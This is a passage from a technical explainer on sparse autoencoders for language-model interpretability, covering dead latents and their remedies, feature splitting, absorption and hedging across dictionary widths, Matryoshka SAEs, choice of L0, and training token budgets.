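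Some latents are dead before training starts. If μ is the average activation, a latent's starting score splits into a constant part and a part that depends on the token:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If the constant part is very negative, no token can bring the score above zero. Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. For random starting directions, they derive the approximate share of dead latents:

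$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 activations. For ReLU alone, t is 0, and for TopK, t is the value at which Φ equals 1 − k/n. With γ = 5, about 20% of latents would start with scores that are always negative. With k = 64, the total share of latents that never fire would be 94% for 8,192 latents and 99% for 65,536. Making the autoencoder eight times as wide would give only 1.7 times as many latents that can fire at the start.

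Language models often have much smaller offsets than this. GPT-2's γ is below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. The same settings left 72% of latents dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. But their standard SAEs had only 8,192 latents, so these results don't rule out dead latents in much wider SAEs for language models.

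### How the dead fraction changes with width

In a TopK SAE with n latents, the average latent fires on k/n of tokens. With k = 32, that is once every 512 tokens for 16,384 latents and once every 32,768 tokens for about a million. As width grows, each latent gets fewer updates on average, and more latents never score high enough to be in the top k.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) retitled their paper on low-dimensional attention outputs *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. This version gives figures for the residual stream at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 active latents per token. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages.

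| Width | Expansion factor | Dead latents | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 | 1.6% | 16,100 |
| 32,768 | 8 | 6.7% | 30,600 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 17.1% | 54,300 |

Quadrupling the width gave about 3.4 times as many living latents, but the return can be much lower. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) tripled the width of an SAE at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B without changing its sparsity. The share of dead latents rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the wider SAE had only 1.4 times as many living latents. They trained on 50 million tokens, which is short for an SAE of this kind, and longer training might have revived more latents.

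The pattern also appears outside language models. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs on 50,000 gradient vectors from an image-generating diffusion model, with k = 32. The share of latents that fired at least once fell from 73% at an expansion factor of 1 to 14% at 32. But the dataset was so small that the average latent in the widest SAE could fire only about 24 times, so some of the latents that never fired may just be rare.

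Raising k reduces the share of dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings used for medical search, and found that 29.4% of the latents were dead at k = 64, 14.1% at k = 128 and 4.1% at k = 256.

### Dead or only rare

A latent that doesn't fire in a sample may still fire on other text. If it fires with probability p on each token, and tokens are independent, the chance of silence over N tokens is

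$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that should fire once in 10 million tokens therefore has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of silence over a 10-million-token sample. Other combinations give these chances:

| Expected firing rate | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| Once in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
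| Once in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Tokens in real text are not independent. A rare name may appear ten times in one document and nowhere else for 100 million tokens. A latent for that name fires once per 10 million tokens on average, but its firings come in groups of ten. The chance that it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens is therefore about 90%, compared with 37% if its firings were independent.

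This makes the large shares of dead latents hard to interpret. In Anthropic's largest SAE, a concept that appeared about once in 12 million tokens had a 50% chance of having a latent. A latent that fired that rarely would be silent in about 43% of 10-million-token samples, even if tokens were independent. Some of the 65% may therefore be working latents for rare concepts, though the published total doesn't show how many.

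The shares of dead latents reported in different papers are often not comparable either. Simon and colleagues test on 100,000 activations, so a latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in their sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible threshold for calling a latent dead, but says the threshold should vary with the setting. In an SAE with a million latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on 0.003% of tokens and would count as dead by that rule.

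Some latents still fire, but too rarely to be of much use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dead latents became more common in their SAEs trained on artificial data at an L0 of 15, especially in Matryoshka SAEs, despite a loss designed to revive them. Most of these latents did fire occasionally, but on average far less than once per window used to count a latent as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

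### Resampling, matched starting directions and an auxiliary loss

Resampling gives dead latents new weights during training. At set intervals, the training program finds latents that have stopped firing and points the weights of each one towards an activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. The latent then fires on similar activations and receives gradients again. Bricken and colleagues used this method in 2023. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 Small, and these baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

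The sudden change in weights can disrupt training. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a collapse in reconstruction on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, where resampled latents had kept their old firing thresholds. Every run that didn't reset the thresholds became unstable at some point, while none of the runs that reset them collapsed.

Gao and colleagues use two different remedies for dead latents in TopK SAEs. One is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction it writes. If the two directions were random and unrelated, they would be nearly at right angles in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A latent that fired would then add a vector that had little to do with the activation, and training would tend to lower its score. This is probably one reason matching the directions helps.

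The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE misses:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Reconstruct the activation as usual and calculate the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the flagged latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use their activations and decoder directions to form a second reconstruction, ê.
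4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

In the earlier two-number example, TopK with k = 1 reconstructed (2, 3) as (2.16, 2.88), so the error is (−0.16, 0.12). Suppose latent D hasn't fired for long enough to be flagged. Its score is 0.2 and its direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and multiplying them gives exactly the error. If D pointed elsewhere, the auxiliary loss would turn it towards the error. But D still doesn't fire in the main reconstruction, because C's score of 3.6 is higher. D fires again only if its score is the highest on some other activation, such as (−2, 1.5), where D scores 2.5 and C scores 0.

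AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses scores the encoder has already calculated. In tests on GPT-2 Small with 2 million latents and k = 32, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in dead latents to using AuxK and the matched start together. With either or both, the number of dead latents generally rose early in training and then fell.

With a flagging window of 10 million tokens, a latent that correctly fires on average once in 10 million tokens would be flagged about 37% of the time, and AuxK could then train it to represent something more common. A longer window flags fewer of these rare latents but leaves dead ones unused for longer.

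### Newer remedies

Later experiments confirm that AuxK can work well, but not always quickly. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it reduced the average number of dead latents at k = 64 from 2,713 to 38, although the 95% interval over three training runs was ±116. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that, with AuxK, SAEs with low k took much longer to clear their dead latents, particularly when they were wide, and some of the sparsest never cleared them all. The version of AuxK that Simon and colleagues tested also sends no gradient to latents with negative scores, so it did little for models with a large average offset.

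Simon and colleagues solve this for those models by starting the decoder offset at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant part of every score. Many SAEs for language models are already initialised this way, and it made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia.

For attention outputs, Wang and colleagues initialise the latents in the subspace that the data occupy. They project the random decoder directions onto this subspace and copy the results to the encoder. For their largest SAEs, they also used SparseAdam, an optimiser designed for cases where most weights get no gradient on a given step. Residual stream activations fill most of their space, so they should benefit less from this initialisation.

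Naihin and Stambler change the score instead. An ordinary score doubles when the activation doubles in length, so under BatchTopK, long vectors can take many of the places in a batch. Their encoder uses

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where x is measured from the decoder offset. With a = 1 this is an ordinary score up to a constant, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. Training chooses a, and in their main experiment it settled at about 0.26.

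Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, keep a latent's encoder and decoder directions matched throughout training, but more loosely than by making them identical. They require the dot product of the two to equal 1. If A is a freely trained vector and v the decoder direction, the encoder direction is

$$w = A + \frac{1 - A\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

A latent with w · v = 1 correctly measures an activation along its decoder direction, apart from any offset. The method needs no auxiliary loss or resampling.

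| Remedy | Tested on | Dead without it | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuxK | Text embeddings, 9,216 latents, k = 64 | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| Centred start | ESM3 protein model, before training | 83% | Near 0 |
| Subspace start with SparseAdam | Llama-3.1-8B attention outputs, 1 million latents | 87% | Below 1% |
| Direction-based score | Qwen3-8B residual stream, layer 27 | 77.4% | 28.2% |
| Aligned training | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, about 4,000 latents, ReLU | About 20% | Near 0 |

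Each of these figures comes from a different setting, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. For the residual stream of a language model, the matched start and AuxK remain sensible defaults. Aligned training looks promising, but the published tests cover only two fairly small models.

### Whether the revived latents are interpretable

An SAE with no dead latents can still have many that are of little use. Naihin and Stambler's main comparison used 65,536 latents at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with AuxK and 500 million training tokens. The ordinary SAE and those with direction-based scores all had no dead latents and explained about 77% of the variance. But when each of eight classification tasks was done with the single best latent, average accuracy was 66.7% for the ordinary SAE and about 81% for the others. Many of the ordinary SAE's latents fired mainly on long activation vectors. Part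 of the gap may come from a weak baseline, since the ordinary SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of vectors were 9.5 times too long.

Only about 20% of latents passed an automated interpretability test, and this share differed little between the SAEs that classified better and those that classified worse.

Simon and colleagues found that, on ESM3, fewer dead latents could come with either better or worse features. They judged the features by counting how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents covered 73. Standardising each activation vector instead cut the dead share from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE covered fewer concepts than the untreated one.

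The dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions may help to spot latents that fire but have learned little. In ordinary SAEs, these dot products fall into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0, and Brzozowski and Chung believe latents in the group near 0 are mostly noise. But the dot product's correlation with automated interpretability scores was only 0.32, so it accounts for about 10% of the variation in those scores and can't replace examining the latents.

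AuxK trains dead latents on the remaining error, so some revived latents may be fitting the nonlinear part of that error. Engels and colleagues got somewhat less interpretable latents from that part, which is some reason for caution. The experiments above compare whole SAEs, but a direct test would compare revived latents with latents in the same SAE that had never died.

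## What a wider dictionary does to individual features

When an SAE gets wider, some of the new latents represent features that the narrower SAE missed. Others change how the SAE represents features it already had. A latent that looked like a clean detector in the narrow SAE may be replaced by several more specific ones, or it may stop firing on some of the text it used to cover. Very narrow SAEs, by contrast, tend to blend features that occur together.

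Spelling is a useful running example because anyone can check whether a token starts with S. "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because every token for the word "short" starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are other words. In this example, the parent has the direction (1, 0) and the child has (0, 1), so an ordinary S word has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that one S word in five is "short".

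### Splitting

Feature splitting happens when several more specific latents in a wide SAE replace one latent in a narrow SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a wider SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. In the running example, "starts with S" might split into one latent for capital S and another for lower-case s.

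Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this kind of split for the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents. They trained a classifier on the k latents most useful for recognising a letter, then allowed it one more. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches), and counted the extra latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. A second latent passed this test for L but barely raised F1 for N.

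Splitting of this kind does little harm. The two latents together still cover the letter, and someone studying capitalisation would prefer to have both.

### Why the loss rewards absorption

Feature absorption also begins when a wider SAE gains a specific latent, but the general latent then stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, the latent for "starts with S" stops firing on "short", and the latent for "short" supplies the S direction instead. Both solutions in the table reconstruct every S word perfectly.

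| | Clean | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A ("starts with S"), encoder | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Latent A, decoder | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Latent B ("short"), encoder | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Latent B, decoder | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on an ordinary S word | A | A |
| Active on "short" | A and B | B |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average active latents | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In the absorbed solution, A's encoder subtracts the child feature, so its score on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. B outputs (1, 1), which reconstructs the whole activation by itself. The SAE becomes sparser with no increase in error.

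Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours every step from the clean solution to the absorbed one. Let δ run from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully absorbed), with A's encoder at (1, −δ) and B's decoder at (δ, 1). On "short", A then fires at 1 − δ and B at 1. The expected sum of the two activations is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent}}$$

where p_both is the probability of both features and p_parent that of the parent alone. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so raising δ always lowers the loss as long as the child sometimes occurs.

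The proof lets B's decoder vector grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, B must fire at 1.41 to write (1, 1), and the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but silencing A lets another latent fire in its place, and absorption occurs in these SAEs too.

Wider SAEs have more latents like the one for "short", and each adds inputs on which the general latent can fail to fire. The general latent can also fire weakly instead of not at all. In one small trained SAE, the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of its usual 1.00.

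### The missing word in Gemma 2 2B

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. One of its latents detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a linear probe detects the S there and the model can output the letter.

A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead of the main latent. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent normally would.

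Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model uses this contribution. They prompted it to name the first letter of each word and measured how far the correct letter's score exceeded the average score of the other letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced this gap far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they took the S direction out of the "short" latent first, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

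They then measured how often absorption happens, counting a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter fired, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. Among Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents, absorption was more common in the wider and sparser ones. It also occurred in every other SAE they tested, including ReLU SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both ReLU and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together.

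Someone reading the texts that most activate the S latent would see it activate only on S words and could reasonably conclude that it detects all of them. Finding the exceptions requires searching for S words that do not activate the latent.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but introduces another distortion, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). Suppose the SAE has only one latent, no offsets, and the same unit vector for its encoder and decoder. If that vector points exactly along "starts with S", ordinary S words have no error and "short" has a squared error of 1, so the average is 0.20. The lowest possible average is 0.15, reached when the vector is about (0.97, 0.23).

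This blended latent has an error of 0.05 on every ordinary S word, but it cuts the error on "short" from 1 to 0.55. Its encoder responds a little to "short", and its decoder adds a little of "short" to the reconstruction whenever any S word appears. In a trained single-latent SAE with the same frequencies, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 in this calculation.

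A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because "short" never appears without its parent, so the blend doesn't make the latent fire more often. A stronger penalty can prevent hedging when two features are only loosely correlated. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the one it isn't tracking.

Absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse and happens only when each feature has its own latent, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and happens when one of the features has no latent. Absorption distorts the general latent's encoder but not its decoder. Hedging distorts both in the same way, which makes the latent worse for detection and for steering.

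To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents and trained both on another 250 million. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that now have their own latents, their decoder directions should move along those of the new latents. The researchers compared this movement with the movement along 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the excess over the random directions shrank as width grew. It was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested.

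A single latent added to one SAE with 8,192 latents came to detect links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links and in many others. This looks like hedging between a parent and a child feature, but an old latent would also shift if it became more specific through ordinary splitting, so the measure may count some splitting as hedging.

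### Inserting a wider SAE's latents into a narrower one

The letter experiments follow features chosen in advance. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared whole SAEs instead. They trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16k and 33k latents.

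A method called stitching inserts a latent from another SAE for the same activations into the narrow SAE. This is possible because the reconstruction is a sum, to which the new latent adds one more term. If the error falls, the inserted latent has added information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the reconstruction now includes some information twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by cosine similarity. They call a latent novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower GPT-2 SAE. The others are reconstruction latents, which mostly represent finer or more specialised versions of what the narrower SAE already covers.

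A short calculation suggests why 0.7 works. Suppose an activation lies exactly along the new latent's direction, and the narrow SAE has one overlapping latent with similarity c. Per unit of squared activation length, the error is 1 − c² before the insertion and c² after it, so inserting the latent helps only if c is below 0.707. In the running example, the absorbed latent for "short" is exactly at this threshold, because its direction, (1, 1), has a similarity of 0.707 with "starts with S". Inserting it next to a clean S latent changes the reconstruction of "short" from (1, 0) to (2, 1), which leaves the error the same size.

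For the Gemma SAEs, the best threshold was about 0.4. The activation there may overlap with several latents at once, since three perpendicular latents with a similarity of 0.41 each would together have the same effect as one latent with a similarity of 0.707.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the SAE half its width. Between SAEs of the same width, only 6% of latents had no close counterpart, so the 43% is mostly due to width, not differences between training runs. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

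Adding all the novel latents, which capture information the smaller SAE missed, reduced its mean squared error by almost 10%. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the error by 18%, from 2.72 to 2.22, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

The researchers completed the step by swapping groups of latents from the narrower SAE for the related reconstruction latents from the wider one. These swaps almost always lowered L0. Individual swaps generally raised the error, but the swapping stage as a whole lowered it on average. Wider SAEs therefore use part of their extra capacity to represent information that narrower SAEs already capture, but with fewer active latents.

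### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in a wide SAE closely match several latents in a narrower one, so splitting does not always form a tree in which each wide latent descends from a single narrow one. They explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A narrow SAE could use six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and activate two of them for a blue square. A wider SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and activate only one. This makes the activations sparser but adds no information, and the SAE no longer represents colour and shape separately.

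A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, to look for latents that combine several features. One trained on the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents had 2,304 latents of its own and used four on average to describe each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

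Given descriptions of the parts of one latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the description of the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% by chance. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder made its reconstruction only slightly worse.

The breakdown explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Like the original SAE, the meta-SAE has a sparsity constraint, so its latents could also be combinations.

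If there were one correct list of features, an SAE of the right width should find a list that is complete and whose features can't be broken into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical. The novel latents show that narrow SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that many latents in wide SAEs are combinations of simpler features. An SAE of intermediate width won't necessarily meet both conditions, because it can combine common features while still missing rare ones.

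This is good evidence that simply training wider SAEs won't produce a canonical list. It doesn't show that no such list exists, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one does. They studied two fairly small models and no SAE wider than 98,304 latents.

### How quality scores change with width

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured three things in autoencoders of different widths: how well a single latent predicts a known property of the text, how well simple word patterns explain when it fires, and how few output scores change when it is removed. All three generally improved with width, although the researchers called the first measure quite noisy, even with 61 classification tasks.

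*SAEBench* reported more mixed results a year later. It compared seven SAE designs at widths of about 4k, 16k and 65k on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of its tests checked whether a concept is confined to a small group of latents, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

One of these is spurious correlation removal (SCR). The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is male and every nurse female, so it learns gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

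$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where A_before and A_after are the accuracies before and after the removal, and A_best is that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 90%, the score is 0.5. Another test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.

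The table shows how scores changed with width. The middle column averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. The last column covers Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Test | Seven designs, 4k to 65k latents | Gemma Scope, 16k to 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better in all | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Generally better in all | Better |
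| Absorption | Worse in all, but only slightly in Matryoshka | Worse |
| SCR | Worse in most, generally better in Matryoshka | Worse |

*SAEBench* plots these changes but doesn't give their sizes in a table. Wider Gemma Scope dictionaries also scored worse on targeted probe perturbation. Scores for classification with a single latent differed little between widths or designs.

Most designs still had lower SCR scores at 65k than at 16k when the researchers repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents removed. They varied the number because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE, which could by itself have explained the fall in scores. ReLU SAEs improved, but they had the lowest scores to begin with.

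Uneven training is harder to rule out, because every SAE trained on 500 million tokens regardless of its width. Longer training might recover some of what the widest SAEs lost. It is less likely to remove absorption, because absorption lowers the training loss.

The reliability of SCR scores depends on the batch size used to train the test's classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared SCR scores with the true quality of 39 SAEs whose correct features were known. The scores ranked the SAEs most accurately with the default batch size of 16, and substantially less accurately with 64. A small difference in SCR between two widths is therefore weak evidence, especially from one model.

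The results from 2024 and 2025 are compatible because the tests measure different things. A wider SAE is more likely to have a latent that predicts a given property well, and its more specific latents are easier to describe. But it can also spread a general concept such as gender over more latents than researchers remove. A wider dictionary may therefore help a researcher who needs a single readable latent and hinder one who needs the whole concept.

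### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, training optimises several nested SAEs at once. Each uses only the first m latents of the full set and has to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S_m \Big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

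Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and S_m is their sparsity penalty, which is zero for BatchTopK. The sizes can be fixed in advance (for example, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768) or drawn at random for each batch.

In the running example, suppose the inner level contains only the latent for "starts with S". Silencing it on "short" would raise the inner level's squared error there from 1 to 2. The latent for "short" can't reduce this error because it belongs to an outer level, so the training loss now penalizes absorption.

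On Gemma 2 2B with 65k latents, Matryoshka SAEs in the usual range of L0 did best on five of *SAEBench*'s eight measures. On absorption and SCR, they led the other designs by 30% to 40%. Above an L0 of 200, the lead often disappeared. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, they had no advantage on SCR, and the researchers suspect that this model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

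Matryoshka training makes reconstruction worse because the first latents have to serve the small nested SAEs as well as the full one, so they can't specialise purely to lower the final error. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs recovered less of the model's loss than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs, though more than ReLU SAEs. The gaps between most designs narrowed at higher L0.

The nested levels also bring back hedging, because each inner level is in effect a narrow SAE. In the example, the best direction for the inner level would be the blend (0.97, 0.23). *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing absorption against hedging by giving each level's loss its own weight. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the right weight can make them cancel. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, a weight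 of 0.25 on the inner level's loss gave almost perfect latents.

On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers weighted each level at 0.75 times the next larger one, from 1 for the full SAE down to 0.32 for the smallest. These SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on single-latent classification, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and still did well on absorption. SCR scores kept rising with heavier inner weights, which the researchers couldn't explain. They don't expect one weight per level to suit every feature, since each pair of parent and child features may need a different balance.

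Hedging doesn't seem to cancel out the benefit of nesting. In tests on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every SAE 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, a shortage that should cause plenty of hedging, and Matryoshka SAEs still matched the true features best. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that useful Matryoshka latents may not recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

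### When L0 is wrong

Even an SAE with enough latents can learn blends of features if it activates too few or too many latents per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that setting this number, called L0, incorrectly leads to incorrect features. The spelling example shows how this can happen when L0 is too low or too high.

Suppose a TopK SAE has two latents but k = 1. With the clean directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one latent can fire on "short", which leaves an error of 1. If the second latent points along (1, 1) instead, the error falls to zero. The limit on active latents makes the SAE blend the two features, even though it has a latent for each.

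With k = 2, the clean latents reconstruct everything, but so do other pairs, such as the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). An ordinary S word activates these at 0.6 and 0.8, and "short" activates them at 1.4 and 0.2. Both words are reconstructed perfectly, so the TopK loss does not favor the clean pair, even though each latent in the other pair mixes the two features. The clean solution uses an average of 1.2 latents per S word, fewer than the two that k = 2 allows.

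The Gemma Scope results in *A is for Absorption* fit this pattern. At a low L0, first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases. At a higher L0, they tended to catch more cases but fired wrongly more often. F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and no SAE latent matched a linear probe.

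The best L0 varies by task. *SAEBench* suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but results on targeted probe perturbation were best above 400. In BatchTopK SAEs, a very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging, although width mattered much more.

The right L0 probably depends on width too. An SAE with only one latent for S words needs one active latent per S word, while the clean pair needs 1.2. As an SAE gains latents for features that occur together, it needs to activate more of them to keep those features separate. Comparing widths at the same k could make wider SAEs look worse than they would at a suitable L0, which may explain part of the decline in *SAEBench*. A fairer comparison would test several L0 values at each width and report the best result.

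### Choosing a resolution

Leask and colleagues see dictionary width as a choice about level of detail, with no single correct setting, and advise researchers to try several widths on the task at hand. Their tests on GPT-2 Small support this advice. As width increased, the best single latent's accuracy rose on some classification datasets and fell on others, while results on targeted probe perturbation generally got worse.

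A person looking for a rare concept needs a wide SAE. Someone studying a broad property may prefer a narrow one in which a single latent covers most of it, because a wider dictionary can split the property across several latents.

Absorption can turn a latent for words starting with S into one that fires on all of them except "short". This isn't a coarser or finer version of any useful feature, and nobody could predict the exception from the dictionary's width. Absorption matters most to anyone who relies on a latent to catch every case of something, such as biased or deceptive behaviour, because an absorbed latent doesn't fire on the cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

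Using narrow SAEs for broad concepts doesn't solve the problem, because hedging can contaminate their latents with whatever tends to occur alongside those concepts. Researchers who want to detect a broad property therefore learn more from a labelled test set than from the choice of width. The test set should include rare and unusual examples, because those are the most likely to have latents of their own. If a latent misses some of them, the researcher can find the latents that fire on those examples and use the whole group, or train a linear probe on the same labels.

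## How many activations training needs before reconstruction stops improving

Many comparisons between narrow and wide SAEs train every width on the same number of tokens, as *SAEBench* did with 500 million. Wider SAEs need more tokens to reach their best reconstruction, so this can leave them undertrained. How many more they need depends on whether training uses new activations throughout or repeats the same ones.

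### How often each latent gets trained

A latent learns from the reconstruction loss only when it fires. With a token budget of T, n latents and k active latents per token, the average number of firings per latent is

$$\frac{T \times k}{n}$$

When 65,536 latents are trained on 500 million tokens with k = 32, the average latent fires about 244,000 times. With batches of 4,096 activations, that is twice per training step. Doubling the number of latents halves both numbers.

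Most latents are far from this average. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of a latent's firing rate roughly follows a normal distribution, so a few very active latents pull the average well above the median. If one standard deviation were a factor of ten in firing rate, for example, the median latent would fire only about 17,000 times.

| Firing rate | Firings in 500 million tokens |
|---|---|
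| 40% of tokens | 200 million |
| 1 in 2,048 (the average) | 244,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 50 |

The 40% in the top row is roughly the share of tokens on which one of the two most active latents fired in the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small. That latent fired more and more towards the end of the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense" if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, a threshold over 200 times the average in this example. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked latents from most to least active and found that their average squared activation roughly follows a power law in the middle of the range but falls faster among the least active.

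Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that very rare features are difficult to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. Explained variance can therefore stop rising when many latents have still been trained on few examples. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens accounts for about one ten-millionth of the variance, even if it makes up an entire typical activation whenever it occurs. Failing to learn 10,000 such features would lower explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points.

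### Tokens to convergence

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths until the error had almost stopped falling. For an SAE with n latents, the number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. With the GPT-4 exponent, an SAE with eight times as many latents needs about 3.9 times as many tokens (8^0.65), so the average latent fires roughly half as many times during training.

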